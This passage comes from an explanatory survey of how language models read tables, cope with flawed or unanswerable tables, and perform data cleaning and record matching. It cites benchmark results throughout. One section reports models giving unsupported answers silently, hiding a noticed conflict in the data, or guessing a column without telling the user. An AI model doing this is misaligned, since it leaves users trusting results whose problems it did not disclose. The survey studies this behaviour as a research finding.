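Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *TABVERSE*, adapted the tasks from Sui and colleagues for newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Both are older than today's leading models. They received no solved example and had to give the answer alone, without any explanation. These are the scores when the models received the tables as text:

| Task | GPT-5.2, HTML | GPT-5.2, Markdown | Gemini 3 Flash, HTML | Gemini 3 Flash, Markdown |
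|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the columns | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Count the rows | 97% | 96% | 98% | 95% |
| Name a numbered column | 95% | 96% | 97% | 98% |
| Give the value at a position | 86% | 35% | 79% | 67% |
| List a numbered row | 84% | 25% | 60% | 50% |
| Give the position of a value | 53% | 15% | 17% | 16% |

Models make few errors when counting the rows and columns of small tables. The low scores all involve row numbers, and the header again causes much of the trouble. According to the prompt, numbering starts at 0 in the top-left corner. That corner could reasonably mean the first column name, in which case the header would be row 0, but in the answer key row 0 is the first row of data.

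Another of their results supports this explanation. When GPT-5.2 read the tables as images, it gave the exact position of a value only 3% of the time, but on average 45% of its row and column numbers were right. A model that always got the column right and always missed the row would get 50% of these numbers right. Some other errors came from values that appear more than once in a table, or from answers in the wrong format. With tables in LaTeX, a typesetting language for scientific papers, GPT-5.2 counted the rows correctly 84% of the time and the columns every time. It was right only 29% of the time when asked for both numbers in one answer, so these errors can't have come from failing to read the table.

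In a spreadsheet program, the header normally occupies row 1 and the data start in row 2. If a model counts from the first data row instead, someone who asks it to correct "row 12" may get a change to the wrong record.

Ahsan and colleagues also asked 700 ordinary questions about the tables' contents. Gemini 3 Flash answered about 65% correctly and GPT-5.2 about 58%. Accepting right answers that included extra words raised these scores to about 72% and 66%. The scores don't estimate everyday accuracy, because the researchers filled half of the test with questions that these two models had often missed when reading images. Models often chose a cell from the right column but the wrong row, or ignored one of the conditions in the question. Counts were often off by one because the model had skipped a row or counted it twice. Across all the models tested, questions that called for a list or a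 calculation were among the hardest, while checking whether a statement was true was easier.

### Does the format matter?

GPT-3.5 averaged 62% on the seven tasks from Sui and colleagues when tables were formatted as HTML, and 56% when they were plain text with separators. The size detection task alone accounted for more than half of that difference. The difference between formats was about half as large for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 also scored about six points higher when the question came before the table than after it.

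HTML is not always the best format, though. It helped GPT-5.2 with row numbers, perhaps because it gives header cells their own tag, but GPT-4o found cells by position in simple tables more often with Markdown (39%) than with HTML (30%). On the 700 ordinary questions, switching formats changed the scores of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash by less than one point. For questions about content, the shorter format is usually better, since HTML's tags around every cell take up space in the prompt.

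### What happens inside the model

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which applies attention. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 open models as they worked on 2,000 questions from four table benchmarks. Most of the models had fewer than 32 billion parameters (the numbers set in training), so the largest commercial models may work differently.

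The researchers used entropy to measure how widely each layer spread its attention over the table. The entropy is 4 bits if a layer attends equally to all 16 data cells of the sales table, and 0 if it attends to only one cell.

In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, attention covered the table broadly in the early layers, narrowed to a few relevant cells around layers 10 to 15 (of 32 in Llama and 28 in Qwen), then spread out again. For a question about which nation had won the most gold medals, attention in Llama's middle layers concentrated on the cell "China" and the heading "Gold". The table's contribution to the output kept growing in later layers. Wang, Qin and colleagues interpret this growth as amplifying information already identified in the middle layers.

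Attention patterns alone don't prove that a model depends on them, so the researchers blocked all attention to the table in one quarter of the layers at a time, in five models. Blocking either of the first two quarters cut accuracy by 44 to 65 points. Blocking the last quarter made little difference to the Llama models. TAMA, a Llama version trained on table tasks, lost only 6.5 points. The Qwen models lost heavily whichever quarter was blocked, so the idea that late layers only amplify fits Llama better than Qwen. The test shows that the models rely on attention to the table in their early layers, but not that those layers scan it in the way the attention maps suggest.

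Attention in the middle layers may help detect errors. For 200 simple lookup questions, the researchers listed the 20 cells that received the most attention in those layers. When the list included the correct cell, Llama answered correctly 66% of the time and Qwen 71%. When the answer was wrong, the correct cell was missing from the list 53% of the time for Llama and 74% for Qwen. But 20 cells can be a large part of a small table, and about a third of the answers were wrong even when the list included the correct cell.

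To see how early a model's answer settles, the researchers also translated each layer's state into a prediction of the next token, a technique called the logit lens. In five of seven models, predictions settled at a later layer for table questions than for school mathematics problems. The differences were mostly small, such as layer 25 rather than 23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Llama 3.1 8B predictions settled earlier for table questions.

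Reasoning in writing before answering raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on Markdown tables from 62% to 67%. Table-R1-7B, a model trained on table tasks, went from 70% to 82%. Ahsan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini for the answer alone, so their results may understate what those models can do.

### Shuffling the rows and columns

In most tables, each row is a separate record and each column has a name, so the order of the rows and columns carries no information. If someone swaps the East and West rows of the sales table, East still sold 18 in Q2. But the model receives different text, so its answer may change.

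Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Table as a Modality for Large Language Models*, tested this with StructQA, a set of 7,500 questions on 500 Wikipedia tables. It has five tasks:

- give the value in a numbered row and a named column
- name the column that holds a given value in a numbered row
- find the rows that have a given value in a named column
- list the distinct values in a column
- list the values in a numbered row.

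Answer robustness is the share of questions for which a model gives the same answer before and after a table's rows and columns are shuffled. It was below 40% for GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and TableLlama, a Llama 2 model trained on table tasks. GPT-4 scored higher.

These figures need care because four of the five tasks use row numbers in the question or the answer. If a different record moves to row 3 and the question is still about row 3, the correct answer changes, and a model that repeats its old answer is wrong. Li and colleagues don't say whether rows keep their numbers when they move. Only the task of listing the distinct values in a column is clearly unaffected. A model can also score well on robustness by repeating its mistakes. TAPAS, an older table model, gave the same answer 65% of the time but got fewer than 5% of the questions right.

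### Giving the table its own encoder

Li and colleagues blame the loss of structure on serialisation, and their alternative, TAMO, adds a separate neural network that encodes the table as a set of groups. Each cell belongs to two groups, its row and its column, so the 16 data cells of the sales table form eight groups. The encoder repeatedly updates each group *e* from its cells and then each cell *v* from its groups:

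$$x_e \leftarrow f\big(x_e,\{x_v : v\in e\}\big),\qquad x_v \leftarrow g\big(\{x_e : v\in e\}\big)$$

Here *x* is the list of numbers that represents a cell or group, and *f* and *g* are functions that the encoder learns. The curly brackets mean that the inputs form a set, so their order makes no difference. The encoder then averages the results and converts them into an extra token for the language model, which goes in front of the text of the table. The model still needs that text, since accuracy on StructQA was only about 7% with the encoder alone.

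The table below compares versions of Llama 2 7B with and without the encoder. In the first two rows, the language model stayed fixed and only the added parts were trained on StructQA's training questions. In the last two rows, the whole model was trained on them.

| Version | Accuracy, original tables | Accuracy, shuffled tables | Same answer both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, fixed model | 38% | 30% | 31% |
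| With encoder, fixed model | 59% | 43% | 44% |
| Text only, fully trained | 62% | 43% | 52% |
| With encoder, fully trained | 69% | 44% | 64% |

The encoder clearly helped when the language model stayed fixed. With full training, it still raised accuracy on the original tables but added only about one point on the shuffled ones, which Li and colleagues designed it to handle. This is likely because the input still includes the table's text, and shuffling changes the order of that text.

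The benefit was also smaller with a better base model. With Llama 3.1 8B's weights fixed, the encoder raised accuracy on the original tables by 6 points, from 72% to 78%, compared with 21 points for Llama 2. The best TAMO version scored 72% on StructQA, ahead of GPT-4.1 (60%) and DeepSeek-R1 (57%), but it was trained on questions from the same templates. On WikiTableQuestions, which has more complex questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 76% and TAMO 46%. A dedicated encoder can make a small model better at a narrow task, but these results don't show that it can replace a stronger general model.

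### Longer tables

Wang, Zheng and colleagues cut tables to sizes from 8 by 8 to 32 by 32 cells and asked models to find cells by position. Accuracy fell sharply as the tables grew, even for GPT-4o, and models found cells in the first and last rows more easily than those in the middle. Part of this decline is probably due to the difficulty of counting to, say, row 17, so accuracy may fall less on questions about content. But even the largest of these tables had only 1,024 cells, which is small for a spreadsheet.

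Longer tables also take more computing time. Standard attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the number of rows roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A table with 100,000 rows and ten columns has a million cells, so software usually has to choose which part to put in the prompt.

The choice of evidence to put in the prompt makes a large difference. *TableRouter* (2026) describes a system that selects this evidence to suit each question. On tables of more than 100,000 rows, it answered 51%, 47% and 61% of questions correctly with three language models. The best of six simpler methods, which included truncating the table and searching it by keyword, reached 33%, 26% and 29% with the same models. All these percentages match whole numbers of answers out of 72, so this part of the test was probably small.

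### Reading the cells or querying them

Arithmetic makes reading errors worse, because a total is right only if every cell in it is. Suppose a model reads each cell correctly with probability *p*, and the errors are independent. The chance that it reads all *n* cells correctly is

$$P=p^{\,n}$$

With *p* at 99%, the chance of reading every cell correctly is 90% for 10 cells, 37% for 100 and about 0.004% for 1,000. To have a 90% chance with 1,000 cells, the model would need to read each one correctly 99.99% of the time, and it would still have to add them up correctly. Real errors are not independent, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the chance falls as the number of cells grows.

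A query avoids it. For the sales table, the model could write one line of SQL:

```
SELECT SUM(Q2) FROM sales;
```

The model needs only the table's name and column names to write the query, and the database returns 57 whatever the order of the rows. The model no longer has to follow a column through the text or count rows, so a query would prevent the skipped and double-counted rows that Ahsan and colleagues saw.

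Having the model write a database query would not fix a misunderstood question. If the user asks for the Q2 total without the East region and the model leaves out that condition, the database will include the East rows in the total. The model may also need to see some of the values, because many databases distinguish capital letters, and a search for "south" finds nothing in a column that contains "South".

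A simple query can't answer some questions about a table. For example, a program could count complaints about late delivery in a column of customer comments by searching for the word "late", but it would miss "still waiting after three weeks" and include "sorry for my late reply". The model has to read the comments. It can label each one separately and leave the counting to code, so the table's length doesn't affect how well it reads any one comment.

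## What happens when the table is flawed or cannot answer the question?

The tests in the last section used tidy tables and answerable questions. Real spreadsheets contain typos, shifted columns and missing values, and a query usually runs on them without an error message. The sales table from that section can illustrate three problems. Its Q2 column holds 15 for North, 14 for South, 18 for East and 10 for West, which total 57.

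A table can contain wrong values. For example, some systems store −1 when a number is unavailable. If South's figure is −1, the column adds up to 42, which looks as reasonable as 57.

The values can also be right but in the wrong place. Here someone has pasted the Q2 figures one row too low:

| region | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 12 | | 11 |
| South | 9 | 15 | 16 |
| East | 20 | 14 | 15 |
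| West | 7 | 18 | 13 |
| | | 10 | |

The column still adds up to 57, but a query for East's Q2 sales returns 14 instead of 18. A script that first drops every row with a blank cell, as many do, also gets the total wrong (47).

Finally, the data can be missing or contradictory. Suppose East has two rows that are identical except that one gives 18 for Q2 and the other gives 25. The true Q2 total is either 57 or 64, and the table doesn't show which. Adding up the column counts both rows and gives 82, which is wrong either way. The model should ask which row is correct. It should also decline to calculate profit from a table that records only sales.

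### Errors in the values

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, tested models on 53 questions about real tables from nine fields, including health, education and business. Data science experts first cleaned the tables, and programs then planted one of five kinds of flaw. These are examples for a table of taxi rides and the question "What is the average fare per mile?":

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
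| Missing data | The distance of a ride is blank |
| Bad values | A drop-off time is 99:99, or a fare is −1.00 |
| Outliers | A short ride costs $10,000 |
| Inconsistent formatting | One fare is "$18.50" and the others are plain numbers |
| Inconsistent logic | A ride ends before it starts |

The programs changed at most 10% of the rows, selected so that the calculation would fail or give a wrong answer on the flawed table. They also produced a repaired version of each table, which supplied the correct answer. To get that answer, a model had to find the flaw, then either work out the true value from other cells or leave out the row.

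The prompts described all five kinds of flaw and told the models to correct or discard bad data. These are the percentages of correct answers for three models from the first half of 2025, on tables with ten columns and about 8,000 tokens:

| Model | Clean | Missing data | Bad values | Outliers | Formatting | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17 | 13 | 11 | 6 | 28 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 with code | 98 | 38 | 42 | 60 | 74 | 30 |
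| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 51 | 57 | 48 | 57 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with code | 85 | 74 | 55 | 65 | 74 | 45 |
| o4-mini | 83 | 49 | 58 | 56 | 74 | 32 |
| o4-mini with code | 100 | 51 | 55 | 83 | 79 | 41 |

Using code, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini handled nearly all the clean tables correctly but did much worse on the flawed ones. Gu and colleagues highlight a 59-point drop for o4-mini on tables with logical contradictions, but the average drop across the five kinds of flaw is 38 points. Each score is based on roughly 50 tables, so one table changes it by about two points.

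The tables ranged in size from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. Without code, accuracy on flawed tables fell almost to zero at 16,000 tokens. When two tables had the same number of tokens, models did better on the one with more columns and fewer rows, because the models tended to work through the data row by row. With code, table size made little difference.

Models with code were generally better at dropping a bad row than at recovering the right value. o4-mini scored 68% when the correct treatment was to drop rows and 45% when it had to work out a value, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 67% and 31%. Dropping incomplete rows takes one standard line of code, but recovering a value requires working out how the columns are related. In the sales example, a column of totals showing 39 for South would let the model recover the missing 14 by subtracting 9 and 16.

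A standard cleaning routine can also damage good data. Given a clean table of an object's movements, Gemini 2.5 Pro used a common statistical rule to remove the most extreme speeds, although all were plausible, and so got the average wrong. In another case, o4-mini's code returned 52,786 for the average number of nurses in a group of states, but the model then redid the arithmetic in its written reasoning and submitted 51,738.

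### Cells in the wrong place

*An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions* (Dutta, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) covers flaws that a person could undo from the table alone. A program made 3,891 distorted versions of Wikipedia tables. Claude Opus 4.5 and then five human annotators removed those that were impossible to repair or did not affect the calculation, which left 506 questions. The original answer is still correct for all of them.

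In 241 cases, the program changed how a value reads by swapping similar characters (S for 5), inserting stray ones, exchanging decimal points and commas, or attaching a wrong label, such as a weight in cubic centimetres. In the other 265, it changed the layout by shifting columns down or rows sideways, merging or splitting entries, or putting footnotes among the data.

The researchers ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in May 2026. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models received Markdown text. For the last column, the researchers also prompted them to correct shifted rows or columns and any other inconsistencies before the analysis.

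| Model | Original tables | Distorted tables | Distorted tables, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81 | 61 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 with code | 84 | 65 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88 | 72 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with code | 88 | 79 | 84 |

The warning helped more when the models could also run code. Dutta and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 68% on distorted tables without a warning, averaged across the two models and five ways of supplying the table, including as an image.

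Columns shifted down were the hardest case. With code and a warning, Claude Opus 4.6 answered every question about rows shifted sideways but only 57% of those about columns shifted down. GPT-5.4 answered 91% and 36% respectively, and the warning did not raise the second score. A sideways shift often puts a name under a heading for numbers, which is visible within a single row. When a column shifts down, almost every cell still contains the right kind of value. The main clues are a blank at the top and a leftover value at the bottom, which are far apart once software has written the table out row by row.

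Dutta and colleagues conclude that models tend to assume a table is well formed, and often discard an inconsistent entry instead of repairing it when they do notice one. This is consistent with o4-mini doing better at dropping rows than at recovering values.

They also fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 3 4B, by training them further on examples of scanning a table, flagging anything odd, repairing it and then calculating the answer. Accuracy on distorted tables rose from 18% to 23% for Qwen and from 30% to 39% for Gemma.

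Gemma improved much more on undistorted tables, from 33% to 56%, so it probably learned mostly how to answer table questions in general. The gains were also uneven. Qwen rose from 0% to 28% on split entries, while Gemma fell from 67% to 33% on columns shifted down. Judging by the percentages, only about six test tables had columns shifted down, so Gemma's fall may be chance.

### Questions without an answer

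A model that repairs flaws well still needs to recognise when no repair is possible. In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this ability separately from the ability to cope with harmless changes. They took questions from two existing collections of data analysis tasks and altered the files in one of two ways.

For the refusal test, language models removed something the answer depended on, or added a contradiction, so that the files no longer supported a single answer. For the stability test, they changed the form of the data without changing the answer, for instance by converting units, splitting one file into several linked tables or adding irrelevant columns. Human experts checked the alterations, leaving 2,340 cases.

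In the refusal test, a model scored 1 if it declined to answer or asked for clarification and gave the right reason. It scored 0.5 if it mentioned the problem but gave a result anyway, and 0 otherwise. The stability test measured how often a harmless change made a model fail a question it had previously answered correctly. For example, if a model solved 50 of the original questions, each with two altered versions, and got 10 of those 100 versions wrong, its failure rate would be 10%.

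All eight models could run code. The scores, in per cent, are averages over the two collections:

| Model | Refusal score (higher is better) | Share broken (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24.2 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 14.9 | 11.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.6 | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.2 | 13.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.5 | 37.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.0 | 12.0 |
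| Qwen3.6 27B | 6.0 | 16.8 |

GPT-5.5 scored highest on refusal mainly because it was more likely to stop, or at least mention the problem, when a column or file was missing. Even so, it answered about two thirds of the unanswerable questions without any valid refusal. It refused fully in only 13% of its responses on one collection and 20% on the other. Prompts that warned about such problems raised the scores, especially for stronger models, but the scores remained low.

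Claude Sonnet 5 led on stability because it did well on both collections, whereas GLM-5.2 was slightly better on one and clearly worse on the other. The results don't show why GPT-5.5 did better on refusal and Claude Sonnet 5 on stability. One possibility is that a cautious model scores higher on refusal but sometimes also refuses when a table merely looks unfamiliar, which counts as a failure on the stability test. Each model's stability score also covers only the questions that model originally solved, so the question sets differ and small differences in score mean little.

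Of the changes that should not alter the answer, adding rows marked as summaries, samples or checks hurt every model's performance the most. A row labelled "Total" at the bottom of the sales table would double the Q2 sum to 114 unless the model excluded it. Shuffling the rows or columns did comparatively little damage.

Models were much worse at refusing to answer when the table contradicted itself than when it lacked information. Across all models, the refusal score was 0.46% for conflicting information and 16.5% for missing information. A missing column usually becomes obvious when the model prints the column names or its code fails, but conflicting rows don't make the code fail. In one test file, two rows described the same batch of kitchen range hoods but gave quantities of 43 and 25. Claude Sonnet 5 counted both rows and reported a total of 1,176 units, when the correct total was 1,151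 or 1,133, depending on which row was right.

Software can make a conflict between two columns look resolved. If both are headed "Total Score", the Python library pandas renames the second one "Total Score.1", but the suffix shows only which column came second. GPT-5.5 found that two such columns differed in 399 rows, then used the one without the suffix because its name matched the question.

The scores for duplicate headings may overstate the danger. In another file, employees' ages and their years since joining both had the heading "Your Age". An analyst could probably tell them apart by the size of the numbers, so a model that guessed might well have picked the right column. Qwen3.7-Max chose a column without telling the user it was guessing, which is a fault even if the choice was correct.

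### Missing the flaw or repairing it wrongly

A wrong answer doesn't show whether a model overlooked the flaw or found it and handled it badly. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, separated the two on 154 of the RADAR tables. Human reviewers identified every faulty cell that could affect the answer and decided how to treat it. Three models then answered the same questions from the original table, from a copy with the faulty cells marked, and from a repaired copy. With code, they answered these percentages correctly:

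| Model | Original | Faulty cells marked | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 47 | 56 | 98 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 25 | 34 | 93 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47 | 58 | 97 |

The share of the loss that comes from not knowing where the errors are is roughly

$$\frac{\text{marked}-\text{original}}{\text{repaired}-\text{original}}$$

which is 22% for GPT-5 Mini, 19% for Qwen Plus and 13% for MiniMax. The gains from marking were also too small to be statistically certain. Most of the loss therefore remained after the models knew exactly which cells were wrong.

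This probably understates the value of knowing the location. The markers wrapped each faulty value in extra text, such as `<<ERROR:18>>`, so a numerical column became partly text, which the code also had to undo. In the repaired tables, each faulty value had already been either corrected or dropped with its row, and in some cases the other choice might be defensible.

The models were also unreliable at finding the errors. When Zhang and colleagues asked only for a list of the faulty rows, GPT-5 Mini without code found all of them in 44% of cases when they were near the top of the table and 61% when they were near the bottom. With code, it found them all in 69% and 72% of cases. Qwen Plus without code found all the faulty rows in 72% of cases when they were together and 56% when they were spread apart.

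A further experiment makes it possible to sort the failures. Each model inspected a table five times, with the rows in a different order each time, and a program merged its findings into one list. The model then received the list and answered the question with code. These are the results for the 141 tables with at least one relevant faulty row:

| Model | Tables with every faulty row listed | Wrong answers on these | Tables with a faulty row missed | Wrong answers on these |
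|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 111 | 54 | 30 | 14 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 94 | 57 | 47 | 37 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 82 | 52 | 59 | 48 |

Of the 262 wrong answers, 163 (62%) came after the model had listed every faulty row. Zhang and colleagues then kept the same lists but replaced the general instructions with detailed ones on how to recover missing values and read inconsistent formats. On tables where the model had listed every faulty row, wrong answers fell from 54 to 39 for Qwen Plus, from 57 to 54 for GLM and from 52 to 42 for MiniMax. Since only the instructions had changed, at least the failures they fixed came from mishandling errors the models had already found.

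Not all of the 163 were bad repairs. Qwen Plus listed an average of ten rows per table, and more than a quarter of them were false alarms. It also listed at least one row in 10 of the 13 tables that had no relevant error. When it answered the question, it had to decide which of the listed rows really contained errors, so it may sometimes have dismissed a real error it had already found.

Together, the studies suggest that what happens depends on the flaw. On the distorted Wikipedia tables, a large part of the problem seems to have been that the models didn't look for errors. With code, a general warning recovered about half of GPT-5.4's loss and nearly two thirds of Claude Opus 4.6's, even though it didn't show where the errors were and gave little guidance on repairing them. On the RADAR tables, the standard prompt already contained a warning, and most of the remaining loss came from the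 repair step.

Unanswerable questions are different because there is nothing to repair. In one of their two collections, Shi and colleagues found that 74.8% of failures were silent, meaning that the model gave an unsupported answer without acknowledging a problem. In some of the other failures, the model recognised the problem but answered anyway. A model that doesn't mention a flaw may still have noticed it. For example, GPT-5.5 had counted the 399 rows that differed but did not mention them in its final answer.

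Differences between the models could also explain part of the pattern. Zhang and colleagues used relatively cheap models. The best of their five with ordinary code access, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored 60% on the full RADAR test, while o4-mini with code averaged about 68% in 2025. The leading models of late 2026 may repair tables better than any of these.

A clearer test would give one model the same flawed tables with increasing amounts of help:

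| Help added | What a large gain would indicate |
|---|---|
| A general warning | The model had not been checking for errors |
| A separate list of the faulty cells | It had been checking but missed them |
| The correct treatment for each cell | It had found them but chosen the wrong repair |
| A fully repaired table | It had chosen the right repair but carried it out badly |

The test should also include clean tables, to catch models that "repair" good data. Researchers could compare the table the model's code finally used with the correct one, cell by cell, to distinguish errors left untouched from errors replaced with another wrong value. For unanswerable questions, they could point out the conflicting rows and ask again. If the model still reports a single total without explaining how it resolved the conflict, its problem is failing to withhold an answer rather than failing to notice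 the conflict.

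## Can a model match records, find errors and fill gaps one item at a time?

Searching a whole table for flaws is hard partly because the model has to work out where to look. Many data preparation systems avoid this by asking the model about one cell, one record or one pair of records at a time. Each prompt is short, but a large file needs many of them, and each leaves out most of the table.

### Turning the tasks into questions

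Narayan and colleagues used this approach in their 2022 tests of GPT-3, adding a fixed question to the name-value pairs. With "Customer" in place of their word "Product", the full entity matching prompt for the two Shah rows would be:

```
Customer A is name: Dev Shah phone: 617-555-0163 city: Boston.
Customer B is name: D. Shah phone: 617-555-0163 city: Boston.
Are Customer A and Customer B the same?
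```

GPT-3 nearly always continued the text with "Yes" or "No", and the program counted anything else as "No". An error detection prompt in their format, with two worked examples, looks like this:

```
Is there an error in country?
country: Japan, city: Osaka? No
country: Brazil, city: Lisbon? Yes
country: Canada, city: Nairobi?
```

The correct continuation is "Yes". The completed lines show the answer's format and the kind of mistake to look for. This prompt also includes the city, unlike the one-cell template.

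For imputation, the prompt listed the known values and ended with the name of the empty column and a question mark. Schema matching was another yes-or-no question, and for transformation the model had to give the converted value.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4o

Narayan and colleagues tested GPT-3 first without examples, then with ten examples (three for schema matching and transformation). In *Large Language Models as Data Preprocessors*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023) repeated most of the tests with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and later added GPT-4o. The table gives accuracy for imputation and transformation and F1 for the other tasks, all in per cent. The specialised systems are the best ones that Narayan and colleagues compared with GPT-3. For entity matching, the strongest was Ditto, a small language model trained on labelled pairs.

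| Task and data set | Specialised system | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, with examples | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, Fodors-Zagats (restaurants) | 100 | 87 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| Matching, Beer | 94 | 79 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Matching, iTunes-Amazon (songs) | 97 | 66 | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| Matching, Walmart-Amazon (products) | 87 | 61 | 87 | 90 | 79 |
| Matching, DBLP-ACM (publications) | 99 | 94 | 97 | 97 | 96 |
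| Matching, DBLP-Google (publications) | 96 | 65 | 84 | 92 | 90 |
| Matching, Amazon-Google (software) | 76 | 54 | 64 | 74 | 71 |
| Errors, Hospital | 94 | 7 | 98 | 91 | 45 |
| Errors, Adult (census) | 99 | 0 | 99 | 92 | 84 |
| Imputation, Restaurant | 77 | 71 | 88 | 98 | 91 |
| Imputation, Buy (products) | 97 | 85 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Schema matching, Synthea (medical) | 39 | <1 | 45 | 67 | 7 |
| Transformation, StackOverflow | 63 | 33 | 65 | – | – |
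| Transformation, Bing query logs | 32 | 24 | 54 | – | – |

Without examples, GPT-3 was fairly good at filling gaps but nearly useless at finding errors. With examples, it equalled or beat the specialised system on every task except entity matching, where its average F1 across the seven data sets was 90, against 93 for Ditto. Its error detection result on the census data is less impressive than it looks, because a much smaller version of GPT-3 also scored 99 with ten examples, though that version scored only 2 on the hospital data.

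GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at filling gaps and matching columns, but not at finding errors. GPT-4o, though newer, did worse than GPT-4 on almost every data set. Zhang, Dong and colleagues note that the prompts written for GPT-3 could not simply be reused for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so each score depends on both the model and the prompt.

When the prompt already included examples, asking GPT-3.5 for a reason before the answer raised its error detection F1 on the hospital data from 56 to 91. But the same instruction lowered its F1 on the DBLP-Google publications from 76 to 60.

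In these comparisons, GPT-4 has the best imputation scores and GPT-3 with chosen examples has the best error detection scores, but both models are long out of date. The data sets had also been public for years, so the models may have recalled some answers from training. Standard multiple imputation is still the safer default for a table that someone will analyse.

### Choosing the examples

Ten examples sounds like very little labelled data, but Narayan and colleagues picked them by hand. They spent up to an hour per task studying GPT-3's mistakes on a validation set, which held 10% of the labelled data, and then wrote examples to correct those mistakes. Narayan and colleagues also measured how much this and other choices mattered, using up to 200 pairs from each of three data sets:

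| Prompt | Beer | iTunes-Amazon | Walmart-Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen examples and columns | 100 | 98 | 89 |
| Random examples | 91 | 87 | 65 |
| All columns included | 77 | 94 | 75 |
| "equivalent" instead of "the same" | 96 | 85 | 100 |

Random examples lowered F1 by an average of 15 points. Changing one expression in the question lowered two scores but raised the third to 100, so neither wording was best on all three. An analyst therefore needs some labelled records to tell which prompt works, even though the method involves no training.

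### Asking for a whole table at once

Most people who paste a table into a chat assistant ask about the whole table rather than writing a separate question for each cell. *Lost in the Pipeline* (Spreafico, Tassini and colleagues, 2025) tested this more casual use by giving each model a 100-row table of American property data and asking whether it could do a named task, such as "data imputation". The prompts included no examples or further guidance.

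Before the test, the researchers added outliers, inconsistent formats, missing values or duplicates to separate copies of the table, at levels of 10%, 30% and 50%. Two more tasks, each using one altered table, were to repair badly structured columns and to find dependencies, where the value in one column determines the value in another.

The general models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. The other two, TableGPT2 and TableLLM, had extra training on tables. The researchers checked every answer by hand for completeness, meaning the share of the necessary points that it covered. These are the averages for each group:

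| Task | Five general models | Two table-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting outliers | 100% | 30% |
| Removing duplicates | 70% | 50% |
| Filling in missing values | 66% | 38% |
| Standardising formats | 62% | 4% |
| Restructuring columns | 56% | 13% |
| Finding dependencies | 38% | 0% |

All the general models addressed every column with outliers, but they often misidentified the outliers themselves, with F1 scores ranging from 0.16 for Llama to 0.66 for DeepSeek. These scores fell sharply as the share of errors rose, although outliers are also harder to define when half the data is bad. Imputation scores were similar at all three error levels. The models recognised empty cells as missing but struggled with placeholders such as −1.

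The general models reliably found exact duplicates but almost never found duplicates with typos. They contributed little here, because ordinary software can already find exact copies. A prompt that compares two records is designed for the harder cases. When asked only for "data cleaning", the models mostly standardised formats and hardly ever looked for duplicates, so naming each task separately should get more of the work done.

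Spreafico and colleagues conclude that general models clearly outperform table-tuned ones, but their test can't separate the effect of training on tables from the effect of model size. The table-tuned models TableGPT2 and TableLLM have 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, while Llama, a general model, has 70 billion.

### World knowledge and local conventions

Performance varies between tasks and data sets partly because of where the necessary knowledge can be found. Product names, restaurants and cities appear all over the web, so a model may already be able to match two names for the same thing. A company's internal codes may appear only in its own files, and general knowledge can't show that "C-17" and "K-40" are old and new codes for one product.

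In the restaurant data, Narayan and colleagues compared GPT-3 with smaller models that they had trained on labelled rows. For cities that never appeared in the training rows, GPT-3 filled in every value correctly and the smaller models got none right. For rare cities, such as "West LA", GPT-3 got none right and the best of the smaller models got half. The groups were probably tiny, but the result for rare cities makes sense, because a model can infer Los Angeles from an address but needs other rows to learn that this data set labels some restaurants "West LA".

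A model that relies on world knowledge can also make a convincing mistake. Narayan and colleagues present GPT-3's zip code of 32533 for an address in Alabama as correct, but Alabama's zip codes begin with 35 or 36, and 32533 is in Florida. A simple format check would miss the error because the answer has five digits.

The software data from Amazon and Google combine both difficulties. GPT-3 failed to match "pcanywhere 11.0 host only cd-rom xp 98 nt w2k me" with "symantec pcanywhere 11.0 windows". Someone who knows software can recognise xp, 98, nt and w2k as versions of Windows. But whether a "host only" edition counts as the same product depends on what the data are for. A shop tracking stock might list the editions separately, while a site comparing brands might merge them.

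### Training a matcher

Labelled pairs can teach a model such conventions. In their survey, Zhou and colleagues also describe training small matchers on reasoning written by stronger models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scale and Generation*, compared several kinds of matcher on nine data sets, using the open Qwen3 models at three sizes. These are the average F1 scores for the largest size and for two older points of comparison:

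| Matcher | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Ditto, trained on each data set | 73.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained, reads each record separately | 81.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, no training or examples | 82.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained, reads both records and outputs a score | 84.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained, reads both records and writes "yes" or "no" | 87.7 |

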